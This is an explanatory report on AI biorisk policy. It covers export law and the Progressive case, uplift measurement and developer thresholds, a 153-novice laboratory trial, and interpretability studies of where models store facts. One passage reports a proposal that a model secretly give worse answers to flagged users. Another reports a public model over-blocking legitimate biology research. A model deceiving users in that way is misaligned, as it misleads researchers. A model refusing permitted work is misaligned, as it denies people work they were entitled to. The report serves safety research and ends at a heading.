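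Over these years, American policy has moved from cutting details out of papers towards stopping the experiments that would produce them. In 2012, the board had argued for acting before a manuscript is finished. But other bodies still use the older approach. *Living Framework and Guidelines*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes scoring each project by the probability and impact of misuse. Some high-risk projects could go ahead with limits on publishing their methods or data.

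### General principles in arms export law

The US rules on exporting weapons come closest to stating the difference between topic knowledge and operational knowledge. They require permission to send "technical data" abroad. eCFR's *Technical data*, part of the government's online code of regulations, gives the current definition, which covers information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair" and similar handling of military equipment. Its examples include blueprints, plans and instructions.

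The definition excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities" and "basic marketing information on function or purpose or general system descriptions". These exclusions closely match the levels of existence and mechanism. If the same rule applied to transplants, anyone could explain what the operation is for and why the body rejects a donated organ, but they would need a licence to tell someone abroad the order in which a team joins the blood vessels. They would also need a licence to share troubleshooting instructions abroad, since the rule covers repair and maintenance.

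The wording works because it defines detail by its use, so a sentence counts as technical data if someone needs it to build or operate the equipment. The Commerce Department's rules for less sensitive goods similarly define "technology" as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, according to Berkeley Lab's export guidance.

The definition of technical data also excludes information in the public domain, however detailed, which weakens the match. Under such a rule, the surgical protocol would need a licence while it was in a hospital's private files but not once a publisher put it in a textbook, though it would be equally useful to a surgeon in both places. Lawmakers have good reasons for the exclusion, since requiring a licence for something in every library would burden honest readers and protect very little. But it means the rule controls only undisclosed operational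 knowledge, which is just part of what a language model might learn.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, a magazine article raised the question of whether the government could restrict information that was already public, at least in pieces. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In February, the magazine sent the text to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

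Officials found that a significant part of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act. They offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

The Act defines its secret category, Restricted Data, much more broadly than the export rules define technical data. The definition includes "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and excludes only what the government has declassified or removed from the category. It has no exception for general principles or for material in libraries, so read literally, it covers a good deal of general knowledge about atomic weapons.

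The magazine argued that a diligent reader could find everything in the article in public sources. The government answered that much of the material had never appeared in print. It also claimed that it could restrict even public information that someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" into something that would cause immediate and irreparable harm. This is the problem of compilation, in which information that seems harmless in separate pieces seems harmful once assembled.

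In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the trial judge, Warren (1979), sided with the government and barred publication of the disputed passages while the case went on. He believed this was the first such order against an American publication. He asked whether the article was a "do-it yourself" guide and answered "Probably not", because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s missed a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year.

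Warren also saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. He thought the editors could make their argument about secrecy without the passages the government wanted to cut. Morland disagreed and held that ordinary citizens needed this information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. His position has some force because his argument was about secrecy itself, and readers can't check a claim that an official secret isn't really secret unless the writer shows them what he found.

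Warren's ruling gives limited guidance on compilation because it did not depend on public information alone. He found that the article also contained vital concepts that had never been public. Still, he treated assembling public facts as skilled work. A writer needs expertise to recognise which facts matter, ask the right questions and guess well where information is missing. Warren's example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few of the magazine's millions of readers could have done.

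In affidavits reproduced in Opinion Archives' *THE UNITED STATES VS. THE PROGRESSIVE*, scientists who supported the magazine argued that many competent scientists could work out the central idea from public documents. They also noted that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript.

The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to public libraries to see what he could find. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, explained in a radio talk preserved by MPR (1979) that he could not tell anyone whether such efforts had succeeded, because the court had forbidden him to confirm or deny other published material. Confirmation would have been valuable even without technical detail, because it would have shown readers which of the many published accounts to trust.

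Letters by other people about the bomb's design then appeared in print, and the government abandoned the case, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government may restrict public facts because someone has assembled them.

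### Where the tests fail

Reviewers and judges in these cases based their decisions mainly on how specific the information was, whether someone could replicate the work from it, whether it was new, and whether the public could already get it.

Specificity is the most natural test, and the export rules handle it best. It fails when a short general idea is more useful than pages of instructions. The government wanted to suppress eleven lines about a concept, and the court that upheld this stressed that once a country has learned the basic concepts, "the remainder of the process may easily follow". Other laboratories would have learned even from the shortened bird flu papers that the result was achievable, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. The test can also remove too much, because surveillance teams hoped to use the particular mutations in the papers. An unlearning method that removes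 specific facts about a pathogen may likewise remove what a public health laboratory needs, even if the model still explains epidemics well.

Replicability is closer to what people fear, but it depends on the reader. A methods section that is enough for a virologist may be useless to a student. By the board's own account, the bird flu experiments used well-known techniques, so cutting the methods from the papers would have hindered specialists least. A replicability test also doesn't account for partial help. Nobody could have built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article, but Warren blocked its publication because it might save a government time.

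Novelty matters to an advisory board because the board can only act on information that has not yet spread. It is a poor guide for choosing a model's training text, because most of that text is old and what helps a misuser most may be an established technique he doesn't know. Novelty can also be hard to judge. Warren thought that Morland's article gave a more comprehensive and accurate account than any earlier publication, so some of its novelty lay in how it selected and arranged known facts, which a reviewer checking each sentence against the literature would have missed.

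Treating public text as harmless by definition is most awkward for language models, because a developer who trained only on public text would have nothing to remove, even though published work can contribute to dangerous projects. *Living Framework and Guidelines* describes an al-Qaeda biological weapons programme that began with open scientific literature, although the group never managed the large-scale attack it planned. The example supports both sides, since the literature helped the group to start but was evidently not enough for it to succeed.

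Information can also be called "available" whether it is on one clear web page or scattered across twenty libraries in fragments that only an expert would recognise. Warren's point about the skill of assembling such fragments applies more strongly to a model, which has already been trained on them and can arrange them for someone who doesn't know what to look for. How well models do this has to be tested, so AI developers tend to ask how much more a model helps than a library and a search engine.

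## Uplift, the measure AI developers use

AI developers call the extra help that a person gets from a model its uplift. More exactly, uplift is the chance that a person succeeds at a task with the model, minus the chance that the same person would succeed with the other resources available:

uplift = P(success with the model and other resources) − P(success with other resources alone)

A model can know a great deal and still give little uplift. Suppose 100 relatives of dialysis patients each try to plan a week of low-potassium meals using hospital leaflets and a search engine, and 90 succeed. Another 100 also have a model that can answer any exam question on kidney nutrition, and 92 succeed. The uplift is two percentage points.

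Suppose couriers are driving donated kidneys to hospitals when the cooling box shows a fault code. With the printed manual and a phone, 20 in 100 couriers clear the fault in time. A small model would fail any exam on kidneys, but it has learned the one line of a service bulletin that explains the code. With the model's help, 70 in 100 couriers clear the fault in time, so the uplift is 50 percentage points.

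Uplift depends on the person, since an experienced technician would recognise the fault code without help. It also depends on what counts as "other resources". If every rival model can supply the same line, removing it from one of them achieves little, even though the models together have made the task much easier. A developer who compared each new model only with the one before could find a small uplift every time while the total kept growing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids this in one of its thresholds by comparing the present with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

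Researchers often report a ratio instead of a difference. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is two. A policymaker can use the difference to estimate how many more people would succeed, and the ratio to see how far the model multiplies the existing risk. Some developers also use "uplift" more broadly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it. This definition covers speed and scale as well as success, so it includes an attacker who would have succeeded anyway, but more slowly.

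### The thresholds

Developers use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that already exist in some form.

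The upper threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

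OpenAI set similar thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. A model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the "Critical" level. Google DeepMind began in 2024 with one level for helping amateurs with known threats and another for helping experts with novel ones. In early 2025 it replaced them with a single level for models that could substantially help people with few resources to cause mass casualties.

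Removing operational knowledge matters mainly for the lower thresholds, because a novice trying to make a known weapon lacks the steps and the troubleshooting advice. A team designing something new needs judgement and a deep understanding of mechanism, some of which remains if the developer preserves the model's general understanding of biology. The thresholds also don't cover a trained virologist working on a familiar virus, who is neither a novice nor someone inventing a new threat.

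### Deciding whether a model has crossed

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it described in a September 2026 report, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 could stand in for scarce experts.

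A developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold without anyone having watched a novice succeed with it. When Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called the step precautionary. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training.

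In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model to write technical reports. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

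However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were, so it seems to have saved a lot of time on work that was not very good. The time saved is an estimate, and the participants' view of what they could have done alone is an opinion, so neither measures uplift as directly as a comparison group would.

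Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these reports, agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold. But he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, and he wants Anthropic to state what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. That request is fair, because the threshold concerns replacing specialists, and there is no obvious way to convert working days saved into specialists replaced.

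### Ways to reduce uplift

A developer can reduce a model's uplift without removing any of its knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, sorts the options by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

| Function | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | What the model knows or can do | Leaving weapons protocols out of the training text |
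| Behavioural alignment | How the model responds | Training it to decline a request for help with a weapon |
| Detection and intervention | Which exchanges go through | Running a separate program that blocks dangerous answers |
| Access control | Who can use which abilities | Checking a user's identity |
| Supporting ecosystem | How well others can defend themselves | Sharing information about threats with governments |

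The Frontier Model Forum also classifies safeguards by whether they operate in the model, in the system around it, or in society. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, is a safeguard in society and works even against someone using a model with no protections.

Only capability limitation is meant to separate one kind of knowledge from another, and it was not standard practice in mid-2025. Every member's safety framework mentioned training models to refuse and automatically monitoring their inputs and outputs. Only some mentioned data filtering or unlearning, and the Forum still listed unlearning as experimental. Its example of what a developer might unlearn was detailed knowledge of dangerous procedures or of "potentially harmful domains (e.g., virology)". The second target is much broader because it covers a whole subject.

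Some of the proposals would push uplift below zero, meaning that someone who trusted the model's answers might do worse than with a library. A developer could train a model on plausible but false instructions, or have the system secretly give worse answers to users flagged as suspicious. The Forum warns that both could mislead legitimate researchers.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare how often each group succeeds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in what they describe as the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, commented on the design but had no authority over it.

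In the summer of 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using language models. The models ran without the classifiers that usually block dangerous answers, so the trial tested the models' knowledge more than the companies' protections.

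The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Staff told them the goals but gave no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

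The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The estimated uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

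The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial gives good reason to doubt the large effect the forecasters expected, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

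Results for the separate tasks suggest that the models helped a little. With models, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without them, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four tasks after the first, a larger share of people with models reached the step.

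Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more from the limited data. They estimated that a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most.

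Those models are now old. Participants started with Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The researchers warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for the most capable models.

### Newer evidence and other kinds of trial

The evidence on later models mostly concerns more skilled people and written work, so it is hard to compare with the trial. The teams that used Mythos 5.2 saved many days of reading and analysis, but they did not have to grow any cells. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been far too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This statement is a reason to expect more uplift than Hong and colleagues found, but it does not show how many more novices would now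 finish the laboratory work.

Uplift depends heavily on the kind of task, even within one generation of models. In trials that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures. Opus 4 was also available in the laboratory trial, where access to models did not significantly raise the completion rate.

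These results are consistent, because a plan is text and language models are good at producing text. They also show why developers should be careful about calling a model dangerous or safe based on one kind of test. In transplant surgery, for example, a model could greatly improve a student's essay on how to organise an operation without making the student any better at joining two blood vessels.

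### Whether a test score predicts uplift

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are much cheaper than laboratory trials, but the novice trial gives reason to doubt that scores on them predict uplift. Hong and colleagues chose the companies' models partly for their high scores on biology tests, including one on solving problems in virology laboratories. According to Anthropic, Claude had gone from below expert level to comfortably above it on that test within a year. Yet very few of the novices who could consult such models completed the central tasks.

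One reason may be that experts write the questions. Experts know the technical terms, ask for exactly what is missing and notice bad answers, while a novice may do none of these. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things.

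A test score also has no baseline, so it counts a fact that anyone could find in a minute the same as one that would take months to find, although only the second kind adds much uplift. In the invented examples, an exam would rank the two kidney models in the wrong order.

The trial does not show whether a better-scoring model would have helped participants more, because they could switch freely between several strong models. To find out, researchers would have to give different groups models with very different scores and compare the groups' success at the same task. Until then, a fall in a model's WMDP score after unlearning is evidence that it has lost knowledge, but only weak evidence of how much less it would help someone.

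### Information or guidance

Anthropic argues that models are dangerous more because they can help someone through a task than because they give access to information. The internet already has a lot of information, but much of it is contradictory or misleading, and a web page can't help a reader who gets stuck. A good enough model could pick out the reliable instructions, explain what the written protocol omits and interpret results as they come in.

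The novice trial only partly supports this. People with models got further through the steps, as the argument implies. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle cells. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

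Researchers also disagree about how far the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The novice trial partly supports them, because more than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, a task that specialists had expected to require a mentor. In an earlier Anthropic pilot with only eight people and basic protocols, everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. But few participants in the novice trial completed the central tasks, which suggests that lack of skill is still a serious obstacle in harder work.

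If guidance matters most, a developer can't measure success by counting the facts a model has lost. A model that can no longer give the dose in a transplant protocol might still be able to help a trainee work out why the new kidney has stopped producing urine.

### Working scientists with unknown aims

Safeguards designed around novices assume that the dangerous user knows little. Anthropic's September 2026 report described five cases in which the users were working scientists. The company banned their accounts for evading its controls, including its blocks on certain countries, but did not claim that any of them intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld their names and countries partly because it was uncertain of their aims.

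In one case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the kind of research that divided the NSABB in 2012. Anthropic's classifiers kept the conversations off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker models had given mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other cases involved toxins and venoms that could lead to painkillers or poisons. The classifiers allowed most of that work because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

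Separating topic knowledge from operational knowledge gives less protection against these users, because they already had laboratories, training and many of the procedures. Claude did add some operational knowledge, such as the doses and experimental designs in the grant application. But it also summarised literature, analysed data and improved their writing, and a model trained on text without protocols could still do much of that.

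Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to trusted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company already sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply to use it. This lets a developer keep the knowledge in the model while denying it to most people, but it can't work for an open-weight model.

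However, checking who a user is does not reveal what they want. At least one of the scientists worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Researchers may not even know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

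The cases are also a selected sample. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking all such work would have stopped far more legitimate research than dangerous research. Anthropic had already faced complaints that its public model, Fable 5, blocked legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

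## Where models keep facts, and whether procedures are kept apart

Restricting who may use a model works only while the company controls the weights. To remove operational knowledge from the weights, a developer would ideally find where the model stores it, delete that part and leave topic knowledge untouched. This would work only if knowledge had a definite location and a surgical protocol were stored in a different place from the information in a patient leaflet. Researchers have spent years looking for where models store simple facts, such as the capital of France. There is less evidence about procedures, and most of it is indirect.

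### Feed-forward blocks as a memory

The feed-forward blocks are the obvious place to look, because in an ordinary transformer they contain about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each block works rather like a card index. Every card has a key, which is a pattern that the text may or may not match, and a value, which is a suggestion about the next word. Leaving out some minor constants, they wrote the block as

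FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position. K is a table with one key per row, and V holds the matching values. To score a key, the block multiplies each number in x by the corresponding number in the key and adds up the products. The function f turns negative scores into zero. The block then multiplies each value by its key's score and adds the results.

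In an invented example, the text so far is "the surgeon packed the kidney in", and x has only two numbers, (2, 1). The first is high in passages about preserving organs, and the second is high in passages about containers. Each value also has two numbers, one favouring the word "ice" and the other "box".

| Memory | Key | Score | Score after f | Value (ice, box) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
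| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (3, 1) | (6, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 5) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (6, 4), so the block favours "ice". No row contains the fact that surgeons pack kidneys in ice. Deleting memory A would change the answer to "box", but it would also change the model's predictions for every other passage that matches key A, such as one about preserving a donated liver.

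Geva and colleagues examined what real keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 memories in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random and found the 25 passages that scored highest on each. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers had more to do with meaning, such as passages about television shows.

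The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but a single memory still rarely predicts the right word. A typical passage activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any one of them. The card index is a fair description of the arithmetic, but each fact is not stored in its own memory.

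Each key and its value belong to one neuron, and there are too few neurons for each fact to have its own. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, has about 240,000 neurons and was trained on roughly two trillion tokens. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore used a separate program, called a sparse autoencoder, to find "features", which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Switching off the features linked to a fact cut the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of switching off the neurons linked to it. The features also responded less to unrelated facts than the neurons did. Researchers still disagree about how much easier features are to interpret than neurons, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests.

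### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, devised a way to find which parts of a model matter for a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record the model's internal state at every layer and every position in the text.
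2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one of the recorded states back. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the answer.

They call the improvement the state's indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

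If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" to 1% and restoring one state raises it to 31%, that state has an indirect effect of 30 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights, by adding noise to the model's representation of each subject's name and then restoring individual internal states. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well. They supported the theory by rewriting single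 facts inside one block, which led to a family of editing algorithms.

Causal tracing shows where information about the answer is present, but not how the model picks out the particular fact it needs. To study this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions and watched what happened to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts on each of two models. Together with related work, their results suggest that recall has three stages. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", they would go as follows:

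1. **Gather the subject.** Early attention blocks combine the pieces of the name "Beats Music" at its last token.
2. **Enrich it.** Feed-forward blocks, mostly early ones, add many attributes of the company to that token's representation. Meanwhile, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the end of the prompt.
3. **Extract the attribute.** Attention blocks in later layers use the relation to pick "Apple" from the enriched representation.

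The enrichment stage depends little on the question. By the later layers, nearly half of the 50 words most strongly associated with a subject's representation appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find operational detail stored separately. If models recall facts about medicines as they do facts about film characters, the name of an anti-rejection drug would bring up its purpose, side effects and usual dose together. The model would separate them only at the end, when it extracts what the question asks for.

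Models also store facts in their attention blocks. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) that extract an attribute often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. The balance between feed-forward and attention blocks varies between families of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-style models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen keep facts more in attention. A developer would therefore need to check where each new model keeps its facts.

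### Why locating a fact doesn't show where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is the place where tracing finds it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion weights, could already complete correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at several layers to make the model give a false answer, and compared the results.

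The tracing barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, though many of the facts appeared to be in other layers.

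Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of change. The one closest to unlearning makes the true answer less likely without substituting another. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They tested only short prompts about simple relations, in models no larger than GPT-J, so the result may not hold for other knowledge or larger models.

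They suggest this happens because information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a model that stops giving an answer may still contain it. Researchers call knowledge erased if it is no longer in the weights and suppressed if it is still there but does not show in the model's output, and a successful edit could do either.

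### Several paths to one fact

In June 2026, a more detailed study of current models gave further reason to doubt that a fact has a single location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined which layers have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two open models with about eight billion weights each, on 2,000 prompts per model. Each prompt had a single-token answer that the model already got right.

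One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". To find out how early the answer is ready, they first copy the representation of "Angela Merkel" from the output of one layer, unchanged, into all the later layers. They call this locking. If the model still answers "German", further processing of the name in the later layers was not essential. They look for the earliest layer at which locking works.

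They then check which of the earlier layers are necessary, using a second prompt, about Bill Gates, that should produce "English". They pass Merkel's representation through only a few chosen layers and fill the gaps with the numbers from the Gates prompt. If the answer is still "German", the model did not need the skipped layers. The search starts at the bottom and skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the team's illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", so layer 4 joins the path and the search continues from there.

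This produces a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough for the answer, but only if none is dropped. The team looked for a second path to the same fact by repeating the search without requiring it to finish by the layer where the answer is normally ready.

| Average or share of prompts | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer by which the answer is ready | 4.61 | 7.97 |
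| Length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer at which the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

(The lengths count the name's starting representation as one step.)

In both models, retrieving a fact usually takes several layers, and about four facts in five have a second retrieval path. Two-thirds of LLaMA's main paths run through consecutive layers, so skipping layers is less general than the paper's title implies. The second paths are longer, end much deeper in the model and skip many more layers. For about a third of the prompts, the team could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

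The finished representation of the name is often not enough by itself. When the researchers gave it to the later layers but replaced everything earlier with the Gates numbers, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of its main paths and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, the rest of the prompt must also have used information from intermediate stages, so even a single path can pass on the fact in more than one place.

Hochman and colleagues think this may explain the puzzle Hase's team found. If a name has to pass through several stages, an edit at any of them can change the answer, wherever the knowledge is stored. By the same reasoning, a developer who tried to delete a fact by disabling one stage might see the model stop answering, even though another set of layers could still produce the fact.

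The study did not test deletion, however. The second paths appeared only when the researchers interfered with the model, so the team cannot tell whether the model ever uses them in normal operation or whether they are leftovers from training. Two paths may also not be two copies of a fact, since they can share layers, and some layers may only convert information that others supply. The position of the second path depends partly on the test. When the team filled the gaps with an earlier representation of Merkel instead of the Gates numbers, LLaMA's second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, almost four layers later than with the Gates numbers.

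However, the search always takes the longest possible jump, so it probably misses other paths, and the real number may be higher. The study suggests that a developer is unlikely to be able to delete a fact by finding and clearing one layer. The results also mean that a wrong answer after a change to the weights is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact.

### A late block that mostly routes

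A part of the model can also strongly affect an answer without storing it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) sorted the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward block by function and found 27 that work together as a kind of switching system. They respond to how predictable the text is and adjust the model's prediction accordingly, often towards common words such as "the" and "in".

To see whether the other neurons supplied facts, he added up their contributions on 160 factual prompts. The right word ranked in the top ten for only 18 of them. Most of those 18 had few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", which leads to "second". On a prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

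He also tested "knowledge neurons", a name earlier researchers had given to neurons that strongly influence factual answers. On 20 prompts, switching off the 20 most influential neurons in this block raised the probability of the right answer by an average of eight percentage points, while switching off attention heads lowered it. Balogh concluded that the neurons strengthen or weaken information from elsewhere rather than storing it.

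This finding concerns one block of a very small model from 2019. Balogh found no similar switching system in the other 11 layers, and he accepts that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers may well supply facts. He predicts that larger models have such a system in their last layer, but he has not tested this. Still, the result matters for developers who might choose which neurons to delete by how strongly they affect dangerous answers. Some of those neurons might belong to a switching system and not store the knowledge, so deleting them would leave the knowledge in the model.

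### Whether procedures have a store of their own

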